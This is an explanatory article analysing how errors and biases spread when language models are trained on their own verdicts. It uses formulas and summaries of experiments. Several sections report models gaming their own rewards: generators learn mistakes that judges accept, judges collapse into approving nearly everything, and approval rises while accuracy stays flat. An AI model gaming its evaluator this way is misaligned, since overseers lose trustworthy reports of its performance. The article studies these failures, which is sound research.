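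These covariances also depend on what the generator writes, so checking them before training isn't enough. Suppose a generator writes three kinds of answer equally often. The first judge scores them 0, 1 and 2, and the second judge overrates the first and third kinds by one point each. The second judge's error is then uncorrelated with the first judge's score. If each extra point from the first judge doubles an answer's odds, the three kinds have probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 after one round, and the correlation is positive. The second judge's average error rises from 0.67 to 0.71, and then to 0.81 after another round. For that average to stay constant, the lack of correlation has to hold in every round, on that round's answers. The same requirement limits what developers can gain by combining several judges.

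### When the generator's own confidence is the reward

In self-rewarding training, the judge changes whenever the generator does. The simplest mathematical version scores an answer by the log-probability that the generator gives it, $r = \log \pi_t$. This simplifies actual self-judging models, which grade answers with a prompt, but it has some empirical support. Lu and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong answers when they gave the text a higher probability.

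Putting this score into the update gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y)/\lambda} = \pi_t(y)^{\,1+1/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the odds of one answer against another square each round. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the wrong one 60% of the time. Over three rounds, the odds of the wrong answer rise from 1.5 to 1 to 2.25, about 5.1 and about 25.6, and its probability rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96%. A right answer that started at 60% would rise at the same speed. A stronger KL penalty slows the process without changing its direction. With $\lambda = 10$, reaching 96% takes about 22 rounds instead of three.

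Here too, it matters which model the penalty refers to. If the original model $\pi_0$ remains the reference, then $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_0\,\pi_t^{1/\lambda}$, and the logarithm of the odds, $\ell$, follows

$$\ell_{t+1} = \ell_0 + \ell_t/\lambda.$$

For $\lambda$ above 1, this settles at $\ell_0\,\lambda/(\lambda-1)$. With $\lambda = 2$, the wrong answer that started at 60% never gets past 69%. With $\lambda$ at 1 or below, there is no limit. A fixed reference model can therefore limit the error's growth, but only if the penalty is strong enough.

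*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of process sharpening, and notes that it pays off when a model's most confident responses are also its best. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give the exact condition. Let $\alpha$ be the power to which sharpening raises each probability, and $P$ the chance of a correct response. Then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\delta,$$

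where $\delta$ is the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones. This is the covariance formula again, with correctness as the feature.

The sign of $\delta$ can change as sharpening continues. Suppose a model writes one particular wrong response 40% of the time, and two differently worded correct responses 30% of the time each. Squaring the probabilities each round lowers its accuracy from 60% to 53%, then 39%, then 17%, because the wrong response is the single most likely one. A majority vote over final answers would have favoured the correct answer, so the result depends on the form of the self-reward as well as on its coming from the model.

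Xiao and colleagues sharpened the output of a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 20 competition-style problems, using powers of 2, 4, 8 and 16. These are the powers that one to four rounds of exact self-judging would give at $\lambda = 1$. Accuracy on one problem was highest at a power of 16, while accuracy on another was already 100% at a power of 2. On several others, it peaked in between and fell with more sharpening. They changed only how they sampled from the model, not its weights, so the experiment tests the formula but not a training loop.

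When the reward is a majority vote, each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by up to $e^{1/\lambda}$. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that the model then converges on whichever answer was most common at the start, right or wrong. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes its majority larger. He, Zuo and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with the average log-probability per token as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its top answer was correct. In the other three, the top answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

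### Stable, but around which answer?

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that loops of this kind become stable and overcome a poor starting point. That sounds like good news about shared errors. They use the same reward, $\log \pi_t$, with the previous generator as the reference model. Their central quantity is

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

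where $y_t^*(x)$ is the response to prompt $x$ that the model itself finds most likely. If the model always gives its top response, $\kappa_t$ is 1. If it gives the top response 60% of the time, $\kappa_t$ is 1.67. Fu and colleagues show that $\kappa_t$ approaches a fixed level, with the effect of the starting value shrinking by a constant factor each round.

They also bound how often the model remains unsure. After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, the share of prompts on which the top response has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less (here $\delta$ is a chosen threshold) is at most of the order of

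$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{\min}}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{\big(1+\sqrt{n\,p_{\min}}\big)^{(T-1)/2}}\right],$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability of the top response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The second term represents the effect of a poor start, which fades with more rounds. The proof assumes that the models available to training include the exact optimum, that $p_{\min}$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero throughout, and that the KL penalty is weak, with $\lambda$ of at most the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

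These formulas don't depend on which answer is correct. In the example above, the wrong answer's rise from 60% to 96% counts as a success because $\kappa$ falls from 1.67 to 1.04. By the theorem, the loop converges on the model's preferred answer, whether or not it is correct.

Average accuracy can still improve. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and initially gives its favourite answer with a probability of 60%. The favourite is right on 70 questions and wrong on 30. Expected accuracy starts at 54% and reaches 68% after three rounds at $\lambda = 1$, but it can never exceed 70%. By the third round, the model is almost certain of the wrong answer on the 30 questions where its favourite is wrong. Reports that self-rewarding training improves scores are therefore compatible with errors becoming more entrenched.

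The claim about overcoming a poor start is also weaker than it sounds. The definition of $p_{\min}$ also covers the initial model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/p_{\min}$. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, so extra rounds, however many, can at most halve the bound.

### How a bias spreads across prompts

The calculations above treat each prompt separately. They explain why a model becomes surer of its answers, right or wrong, but not why a training loop would push all its answers in one direction, for instance by making them longer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) traces this to parameters that affect many prompts at once.

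Ding's model has $N$ problems with two possible answers each, and the reward goes to whichever answer wins a majority among three samples. The preference on each problem depends on one parameter specific to that problem and one shared by all problems. A problem's own parameter receives a $1/N$ share of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives signal from every problem. Adding problems therefore slows learning on each one but does not slow the drift of the shared parameter.

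At first, different problems favour different answers, and their effects on the shared parameter cancel out. Random sampling then creates a small imbalance. The imbalance grows while the model gives each answer a probability between 21% and 79%, and shrinks once the probabilities move outside that range. With more problems, the probabilities stay in the range for longer, so the imbalance has more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, it grows large enough that the model gives the same answer to every problem.

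In one set of simulations, the model initially preferred the right answer on 80% of problems and gave its preferred answer a probability of about 62%. The critical number of problems was about 536. Accuracy stayed near its initial level with fewer problems than that, but with more it fell to chance while the majority-vote reward rose. This matches the experiments of He and colleagues, in which training was stable on small sets of problems but not on large ones.

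Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare sums of digits. A version built without such a shared direction never collapsed, but adding the direction back made it collapse. Measurements of the initial network correctly predicted whether training would collapse in 71% of cases, and most of the errors were missed collapses. A bonus for using the two answers in equal numbers kept the model from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because another shared pattern, unrelated to the task, replaced the first.

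These are toy problems with two answers, so the critical numbers mean little for a large language model. But the mechanism suggests that errors are most likely to spread when many different prompts can reinforce them. Almost any prompt can reinforce a preference for long answers, while a wrong boiling time for eggs is reinforced mainly by questions about eggs.

### A simple model of bias over several rounds

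A single equation can illustrate how an anchor, a judge's own bias and its dependence on the generator combine. It is a simplification, not a fit to any training run. Let $b_t$ be the generator's bias at the start of round $t$, for example how far its average answer exceeds the ideal length. Then

$$b_{t+1} = (1-m)\,b_t + a\,b_t + s.$$

The anchor removes a share $m$ of the existing bias $b_t$ each round. The term $a\,b_t$ is the bias added because the judge favours what the generator already favours, and $a$ measures how strongly the judge depends on the generator. The constant $s$ is the bias added by the judge's own fixed bias. If $a$ is smaller than $m$, the bias settles at $s/(m-a)$; otherwise it grows without limit.

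The table starts from an unbiased generator and sets $s = 0.2$.

| Anchor and judge | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m = 0.3$, $a = 0$ | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| $m = 0.3$, $a = 0.1$ | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| $m = 0.3$, $a = 0.4$ | 0.20 | 0.66 | 3.19 | No limit |
| $m = 0$, $a = 0$ | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.00 | No limit |

Making the judge independent of the generator ($a = 0$) does not remove the bias, because the judge still has a fixed bias of its own. Without an anchor, this alone adds 0.2 every round. With an anchor, raising $a$ from 0 to just 0.1 increases the final bias by half.

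The four cases still differ fairly little after three rounds. Many experiments on self-judging models stop after three or four rounds, which makes it hard to tell whether a bias will level off or keep growing.

If every round restarts from the original model, $m = 1$ and the bias settles at $s/(1-a)$ as long as $a$ is below 1. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that amplification vanished when DPO restarted in this way. The log-odds formula for self-judging with a fixed reference model has the same form, with $m = 1$ and $a = 1/\lambda$.

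The equation is least realistic for large biases. A feature cannot appear in more than 100% of answers, and the factor $p(1-p)$ slows its growth well before that. The pull of the anchor and the judge's dependence would also change during training.

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) also uses linked equations for a model's two roles, but they describe ability rather than bias. The model starts out better at checking answers than at solving problems, and this gap drives improvement. Solving improves faster than checking, so the gap closes and progress levels off. An error that the model makes in both roles creates no gap, so these equations can't show whether it is growing.

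### Errors that the judge catches and errors that it misses

Length bias can affect nearly every answer. With outright mistakes, the judge catches some and misses others, and training treats the two groups differently. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) models a loop in which a judge accepts or rejects a small student model's answers. When the judge rejects an answer, a stronger teacher model answers the question, and the student learns from the teacher's answer. This is imitation rather than preference training, but the judge also decides which answers need correcting.

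Let $D_t$ be the share of questions with errors that the judge detects, and $B_t$ the share with errors that it misses, which the paper calls its blind spot. One round changes them as follows:

$$D_{t+1} = (1-c)\,D_t, \qquad B_{t+1} = B_t - g\,(D_t - D_{t+1}) + \alpha\,B_t.$$

Training corrects a fraction $c$ of the detected errors. Some of that improvement carries over to the missed errors, at a rate $g$. The last term applies only if the student also trains on its own accepted answers, since these include the errors that the judge missed. (This $\alpha$ is not the sharpening power above.) The model assumes that the judge's blind spot, the mix of questions and the rates stay constant, and that the teacher's errors eventually become negligible.

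The lenient judge from the earlier example catches 40 of the generator's 200 errors and misses 160. If none of the improvement carries over, training on the teacher's corrections eventually removes the 40 and leaves the 160. The judge's false-positive rate then rises from 80% to 100%, although the judge has not changed. If half of the improvement carries over, 140 errors remain.

If the student also trains on its accepted answers, with $c = g = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the number of missed errors goes from 160 to 158, 161, 166 and 174 over four rounds. Detected errors halve each round, from 40 to 2.5. Anyone relying on the judge would see steady progress even though missed errors rose overall.

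Rajput and colleagues tested the model on an artificial task, sorting inputs into ten categories. At the start, the student made errors that the judge missed on 33.4% of inputs. After eight rounds of learning from the teacher's corrections, this rate fell to 24.9%, or to 29.6% when the student also learned from its own accepted answers. Training on accepted answers therefore made the loop less effective, but it did not make the missed errors grow. The judge's estimate of the error rate was under 5% in both cases.

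The researchers could not use real language models to test the prediction that missed errors would persist as the student improved, because every version of the loop made the student worse. They did find evidence against the assumption that the blind spot stays fixed. The same judge had a false-positive rate of 12% for a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% for one with 14 billion. If a student's errors also become more convincing as it improves during training, the blind spot will change during training too.

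### Two models that train on each other's output

Retraining the judge in every round gives errors another path, from the generator to the judge and back. The closest general analysis, *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), studies two models that train on each other's output, though neither judges the other. A generator and judge that train together have a similar structure, since updating either one changes the other's training data.

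In each round, both models train on a mixture of fixed real data, synthetic data from either model, and synthetic data that people have selected according to their preferences. The analysis makes three main assumptions about each model:

- The training loss has a single minimum and curves upwards around it at a rate of at least $\gamma$ (strong convexity).
- The gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most $L$ when the data or the parameters change (smoothness).
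- The training data shift by at most $\varepsilon$ for each unit of change in the two models' parameters (sensitivity).

Together, these assumptions mean that when the pair changes, each model moves in response by at most $u = L\varepsilon/\gamma$ per unit of change. Zhang and colleagues prove that if $u is small enough for both models, the pair converges to a single stable point from any starting point. When both models have the same $u$, the condition is $u < 1/4$. A large enough share of real data also guarantees convergence, because real data stay fixed and make the mixture less sensitive to the models. Large neural networks do not satisfy strong convexity, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to verify for such networks.

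As with a single self-judging model, a stable point can still be biased. Suppose each model's bias is one number. The first model's bias is 0.2 plus $k$ times the second's, and the second's is $k$ times the first's. With $k = 0.5$, they settle at 0.27 and 0.13. With $k = 0.9$, they settle at 1.05 and 0.95, so a small bias in one model has become a large bias in both. In the setting Zhang and colleagues study, once there is enough real data for convergence, the difference from training on real data alone is at most proportional to the share of synthetic data.

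They also show that adding human-selected data to one model can make that model worse by the standard used to select the data. Their algebraic example is not fully convincing, because with its numbers, repeated training would drive the models away from the stable point. An experiment with two image generators gives better evidence. A formula simulated human selection, favouring warm colours for one model and cool colours for the other. They then raised the share of selected data in the warm-colour model's training from 50% to 60%. Its score for warm colours rose when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but fell when the proportion was higher, because some of the extra "selected" data then came from the model with the opposite preference.

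## What happens when models are trained on their own verdicts?

According to the formulas above, a self-judging loop can raise a model's average score while entrenching some of its errors. The first experiments, in 2024, mostly reported improvement in both answering and judging. Later experiments compared the judge's verdicts with an answer key kept out of training and found that in some loops, the judge's approval rose but accuracy did not.

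### Early reports of improvement

Yuan and colleagues tested their self-rewarding Llama 2 model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests. For each request, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo and picks the better one. The model won 9.9% of these comparisons before training on its own grades ($M_1$), 15.4% after one round ($M_2$) and 20.4% after two ($M_3$). The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found that each later model had a larger lead over a baseline without self-training.

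The judge seemed to improve as well. On pairs of answers that people had written and ranked, it agreed with the human ranking 78.7% of the time as $M_1$, 80.4% as $M_2$ and 81.7% as $M_3$. But training on the grading examples, which the researchers had filtered using human rankings, improved agreement more than the loop did. A model that had never trained on those examples scored 65.1%, so they added 13.6 points, while two rounds of self-training added 3. The test is also weak evidence about shared errors, because the judge was grading people's answers rather than its own.

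Yuan and colleagues thought that the growing length of the answers might explain part of the higher win rate. Accuracy also fell between $M_1$ and $M_3$ on tests with answer keys, from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K (school maths problems) and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions (factual questions). The researchers suggested that the training prompts had little to do with these tests. They expected the gains to level off, and left open whether the model could learn to raise its own grades without writing better answers (reward hacking). The loop also relied partly on another model, Claude 2, which compared checkpoints to decide when training should stop.

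Wu and colleagues reported gains over four rounds with Meta-Rewarding, a method that also trains the model's judging. GPT-4 again did the grading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on the length-corrected AlpacaEval score, and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 more difficult requests. The method included a rule to control answer length, which kept answers at about 2,000 characters. With the same rule but no training on judgements, the model reached 35.5% on AlpacaEval and 27.3% on Arena-Hard.

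The judge also drifted during training. When the meta-judge compared two judgements that gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time one round later. When the scores were the same, its preference for whichever judgement came first rose from 48% to 88%. The judge's average score also rose, from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. All the answers in this test came from the original model, so the higher scores can't reflect better answers.

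Wu and colleagues concluded that the bias towards high scores made it harder for the judge to tell answers apart, and that the order bias prevented further progress in the third round. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last. They measured these biases directly and found that they grew between rounds, even as the self-judging model's benchmark scores kept rising.

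### Two models that teach each other

In Mutual-Taught, Shi and colleagues kept the generator and reward model separate but trained each on data from the other. Their generator, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, raised its length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 23.1% to 54.1% after two updates. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, even though the generator trained on more of the data.

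The reward model's score on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. The whole gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, while changes in the other three categories cancelled out. The retrained reward model was also better at training a different generator, Mistral-7B, so it had not just adapted to the generator it was paired with.

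Errors had fewer chances to accumulate here than in a loop that retrains the same reward model indefinitely. Each retraining started from the original reward model and mixed in pairs that the original had labelled. Without those pairs, the reward model got slightly worse. Shi and colleagues also stopped training if no new version of the generator beat the old one in at least 60% of comparisons. But the reward model judged those comparisons, so this rule had the same weakness as the filter described earlier. The researchers warn that the generator may over-optimise if the rounds continue without limit.

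More recently, *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) succeeded with a single model and no outside labels. Qwen3-8B wrote four answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs. An answer earned a reward for winning comparisons, and a verdict earned one for agreeing with the overall ranking. The model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 52.4% to 59.9% within a few dozen training steps.

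The reward for verdicts encourages the judge to be consistent, even when it is wrong. If the model overrates long answers in most comparisons, a verdict that favours the long answer agrees with the ranking and earns the reward. Ou and colleagues therefore compared answers in both orders and ignored pairs whose answers differed greatly in length. When they stopped comparing both orders, the judge came to favour whichever answer appeared second. When they stopped filtering pairs by length, the average summary grew beyond 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 600 with the filter.

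### A judge that approves more wrong answers

GPT-4's preferences are an imperfect check on a self-judging model, because different models often share preferences and mistakes. Zhou used an answer key instead. In each round, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions, scored them from 0 to 1, and approved those that scored at least 0.5. DPO then trained the model on pairs of one approved and one rejected answer to the same question. Afterwards, a program checked the model's final answers to 1,319 other questions against the key, which was not used in judging or training.

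With the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's approval rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In one of these runs, which Zhou breaks down in detail, the judge approved 65.1% of wrong answers before training and 90.6% after. It approved about 96% of right answers both times, so by the end its approval gave almost no information about whether an answer was right.

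The main setting suppressed reasoning, which is why accuracy on school maths was so low. Zhou switched off the model's thinking mode and told it to return only a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed format. He did this deliberately, to lower the generator's accuracy without changing the questions. The same model solved about 93% of these problems when it worked out its own answer as a judge. During training, the judge also had little room to reason, because its verdicts were limited to 256 tokens. The headline figures therefore describe a model working far below its ability and don't predict what would happen to one that can reason freely about the same problems.

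It matters for the theory whether the generator, the judge, or both changed. Zhou describes one model in both roles but does not state whether the judge inside the loop used the updated weights in each round. A separate measurement shows that approval of wrong answers could rise without any change in the judge. Zhou froze the original model and had it judge wrong answers given to 128 test questions before and after training. Its approval rate for these answers rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion model, and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion model. The number of wrong answers barely changed, but the generator had learned to make mistakes that the original judge was more likely to accept.

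Length bias doesn't explain this, because the wrong answers the judge approved became shorter on average. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. Judges from other model families also approved more of them after training, so the mistaken approvals were not specific to one model.

To test whether DPO itself caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than one point. With the judge's verdicts as the reward, approval had risen by 14 points in the matching comparison while accuracy stayed flat, so the inflation came from the verdicts.

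Zhou also ran the loop three times, for five rounds each. Approval rose to about 90% and stayed there, while accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points, which was within the variation between runs. The main runs had reached 94% approval after at most two rounds, so the longer runs show that the inflation persists, but not that it keeps growing. Approval had little room to rise above 90%.

Inflation does not always occur. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, while accuracy stayed at about 24%. In those three runs, the judge's approval rate for wrong answers rose from 54% to 75–82%. The other two runs, which differed from these only in random seed, showed no significant change. The models with inflated approval also wrote longer answers, and at least 40% of their answers hit the length limit, up from 14%. Different models'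 answers may therefore gain approval in different ways.

A strict judge may leave less to exploit, but the evidence is mixed. Llama-3.1-8B initially approved only 13% of its own wrong answers, and its approval and accuracy diverged less during training. But of the three Qwen judges in the frozen-judge test, the one that began strictest ended up approving the most wrong answers.

### How large can the gap become?

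Let $a$ be the generator's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge approves, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it approves. Its overall approval rate $p$ is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

Subtracting accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a.$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge approves, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge approves everything ($f = t = 1$), where it equals the share of answers that are wrong.

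The lenient judge in the earlier example, with $a = 0.8$, $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.8$, approves 92% of answers, so its gap is 12 points out of a possible 20. The strict judge approves 68%, so its gap is −12 points. A negative gap means the judge wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly approves.

Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but with the generator's current accuracy it cannot fail, because no judge can approve more than 100% of answers. Zhou compares the gap after training with the accuracy before it, and that version could fail if training made the generator less accurate. What the experiments add is how close the gap comes to its limit:

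| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
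| 4 billion parameters, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not reported |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The third row comes from a single run on altered maths problems. Its gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to approve, and the judge still approved more than half of them. On harder problems, a judge with the same false-positive rate would approve many more wrong answers.

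Low accuracy can also come from hard tasks rather than suppressed reasoning. Zhou tested this on recent programming problems with a small Qwen3 model that was free to reason. Its programs passed hidden tests about 30% of the time. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and its own judge picked the best. The judge's approval rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points when it had one program to choose from and by 59 points when it had 16, while the true pass rate of the chosen programs only rose from 27% to 29%. Having more programs to choose from mainly increased how often the judge picked and approved an incorrect one. The experiment involved no training, so it can't show what several rounds of training would do.

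### Noise, coupling and over-reward

Tan and colleagues use three measures to separate a judge's general leniency from its tendency to follow the generator's beliefs. Suppose the generator writes $G$ answers to a question. Let $r_i$ be the reward answer $i$ receives, and $r_i^*$ the reward it should receive (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Let $\tilde r_i$ be the reward implied by the generator's own answers, for instance by majority vote.

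Reward noise is the average size of the error:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*|.$$

Policy–reward coupling measures how closely the reward follows the generator's own view:

$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde r_i|.$$

The third measure shows whether errors lean towards rewarding too much or too little. Let $\mathrm{FN}$ be the total reward that right answers should have received but did not, divided by $G$, and $\mathrm{FP}$ the total that wrong answers received, also divided by $G$. With $a$ as the share of answers that are right,

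$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\mathrm{FN}}{\mathrm{FP}} - \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If errors were equally likely on right and wrong answers, the two terms would be equal on average. A negative value means the judge tends to over-reward.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Four answers are right, five give the same wrong number, and one gives a different wrong number. The judge approves three of the right answers and all five that share the wrong number. It is mistaken on six of the ten answers, so the noise is 0.6. A majority vote would have rewarded only the five matching wrong answers. The judge's rewards differ from the vote's only on the three approved right answers, so the coupling is 0.7. The judge failed to reward one right answer and rewarded five wrong ones, so the skew is $1/5 - 4/6$, or about −0.47.

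High coupling indicates shared errors only on questions where the generator's most common answer is wrong. When that answer is right, rewards that follow it perfectly have a coupling of 1 and no noise.

These properties usually change together, so Tan and colleagues created artificial rewards to vary each one separately. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic problems, starting from perfectly accurate rewards. They first flipped some rewards at random to set the noise, then flipped rewards unevenly to change the balance between over- and under-reward. Finally, they made the rewards follow the model's current predictions to varying degrees to change the coupling.

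At the same noise level, over-reward did more harm than under-reward. Withholding a reward from a right answer weakens a useful update, but rewarding a wrong answer also pushes the model towards the mistake. If a judge is going to make errors, it therefore does less damage by being too strict than too lenient.

Closer coupling strengthened both right and wrong updates. It improved final performance when the model's most common answer was right, but reinforced the mistake when that answer was wrong. This result in a trained model matches the pattern in the formulas for sharpening.

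Tan and colleagues then compared real self-assigned rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition-style problems and tested it on six sets of maths questions, with eight attempts per question:

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote of the model's answers | 33.0% | 47.1% |
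| How often the model gives the answer | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| The model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |

Majority voting raised average accuracy, but the model became less likely to find the right answer at least once in eight attempts. It gave its most common answers even more often, which helped where they were right, but it lost some solutions that it used to find occasionally.

The self-judging model did worst and finished far below where it started. Coupling, meaning how closely rewards follow the model's own view, can't alone explain this, because it was lower overall for the judge than for majority voting. The judge's coupling could still be high on wrong answers, though. Tan and colleagues found that, across the self-assigned rewards, noise built up during training and became increasingly skewed towards over-reward. An ensemble of models reduced both problems.

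### When the judge becomes more lenient

In Zhou's frozen-judge test, the generator learned to exploit a judge that did not change. When both roles share parameters, training can also make the judge more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions such as word limits or a required number of bullet points. Another model turned each prompt into a checklist. Command R7B then judged its own answers by replying yes or no to each item, and training rewarded answers that passed more items.

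IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. The model followed the instructions on 73.9% of them at the start and 55.1% after 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this failure "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves nearly every answer, whether or not it meets the requirement.

One proposed explanation is correlated priors, meaning that the judge starts with the same tendencies as the generator. The judge may then be most overconfident about the answers the generator is most likely to produce. A judge can therefore look accurate on a general test and still do badly on the answers it marks during training.

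The second explanation, gradient coupling, is that when the generator and judge share parameters, each update can change both. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points and the model writes four. The model can earn a higher reward by learning to write three, or by learning to accept four when judging. A generator with a separate judge can only do the first. With shared parameters, either change raises the measured reward, and nothing in the training objective favours learning to write three.

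A comparison with fixed judges helps separate the effect of shared blind spots from the effect of changes to the judge. When a frozen copy of the original Command R7B was the judge, the trained model scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost the same as before training. With two stronger outside models as judges, it scored 82.4% and 84.0% at the same point. The frozen copy began with the same blind spots as the self-judging model, which may explain why training brought no gain. Those blind spots alone don't explain the self-judging model's 19-point loss, which suggests that changes to the judge caused much of it. The comparison isn't exact, because the self-judging run lasted twice as long. With several safeguards, including labelled examples for the judge, self-judging improved the score to 77.0%, still well below the results with outside judges.

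### Why some loops improved and others failed

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The early successes were measured mainly by GPT-4's preferences, while the failures were found with answer keys and automatic checks. If GPT-4 overrates some of the same features as the judge used in training, its scores will rise along with the judge's. Yuan and colleagues found both kinds of result in the same model, with higher win rates but slightly lower accuracy in maths. Still, GPT-4's biases are unlikely to explain all of the gains. The later scores were corrected for length, and in a blind comparison people also preferred the self-trained models, although the comparison used only 50 prompts and the raters were the researchers themselves.

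The tasks also differed in how much the generator could improve. A model answering everyday requests may already write good answers some of the time, and may be able to recognise them, for instance when one answer covers the whole question and another only half. Training can then make good answers more common without teaching the model anything new. In Zhou's main setting, the generator had to do arithmetic with its reasoning suppressed, and even training with the answer key raised accuracy by only 3 points. Because accuracy was hard to improve, the generator could increase its reward more easily by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

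Most of the successful loops also used outside information. Yuan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues started with grading examples based on human rankings, and Shi and colleagues kept returning to their original reward model. When Ou and colleagues reran the two earlier methods on Qwen3-8B without the human-based examples, Self-Rewarding scored 51.3%, slightly below the untrained model's 52.4%, and Meta-Rewarding scored 54.7%. Qwen3-8B is newer and stronger than the models in the original experiments, so the missing examples may not be the only reason for the smaller gains. Ou and colleagues' own method did better without outside labels, but its safeguards against length and order bias came from people who already knew about those biases, and there is no such safeguard against a mistake that nobody has noticed.

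The amount of training may matter too. Ou and colleagues trained for a few dozen steps, and Yuan and colleagues for two rounds of self-judging, whereas the model that lost 19 points on IFEval trained for 400 steps. But stopping early is not a reliable safeguard. In Zhou's main experiment, approval rose by 22 points within two rounds of 128 questions each, while accuracy did not improve.

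## When do biases hold steady or fade instead?

In experiments with repeated self-training, a model's biases often hold steady or fade, depending on how each round starts, where the labels come from and how many errors are left to exploit. Some theory instead predicts that repeated self-training always strengthens biases. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that if a model learns from the examples in its prompt roughly as Bayesian inference would, training each generation on the last one's output steadily amplifies the biases the model started with.

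### Training on a predecessor's text

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues ran the broadest test, described in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (an idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated). They studied seven traits: flattery, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious faith in luck, a mystical and effusive tone, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and a tendency to give harmful advice, such as risky financial tips. For each trait, they trained a "seed" model on a small set of model-written examples, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 prompts for trait strength and coherence, each on a scale of 1 to 100.

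Let $s(M_j)$ be the trait score after cycle $j$. A run counted as amplification if

$$\max_{j \ge 4}\,\big[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\big] \ge 15.$$

Roe and colleagues chose a 15-point threshold to stay above the noise in the scores. This rule can miss slow growth, since a trait that gained two points in each of six cycles would not count.

In the supervised fine-tuning runs, each cycle restarted from the original model, so traits could pass to the next cycle only through the text. Traits mostly persisted or decayed. Using more text per cycle helped them persist, in some runs for 20 cycles, but did not make them grow. In the exceptions, growth was fragile. Faith in luck grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle.

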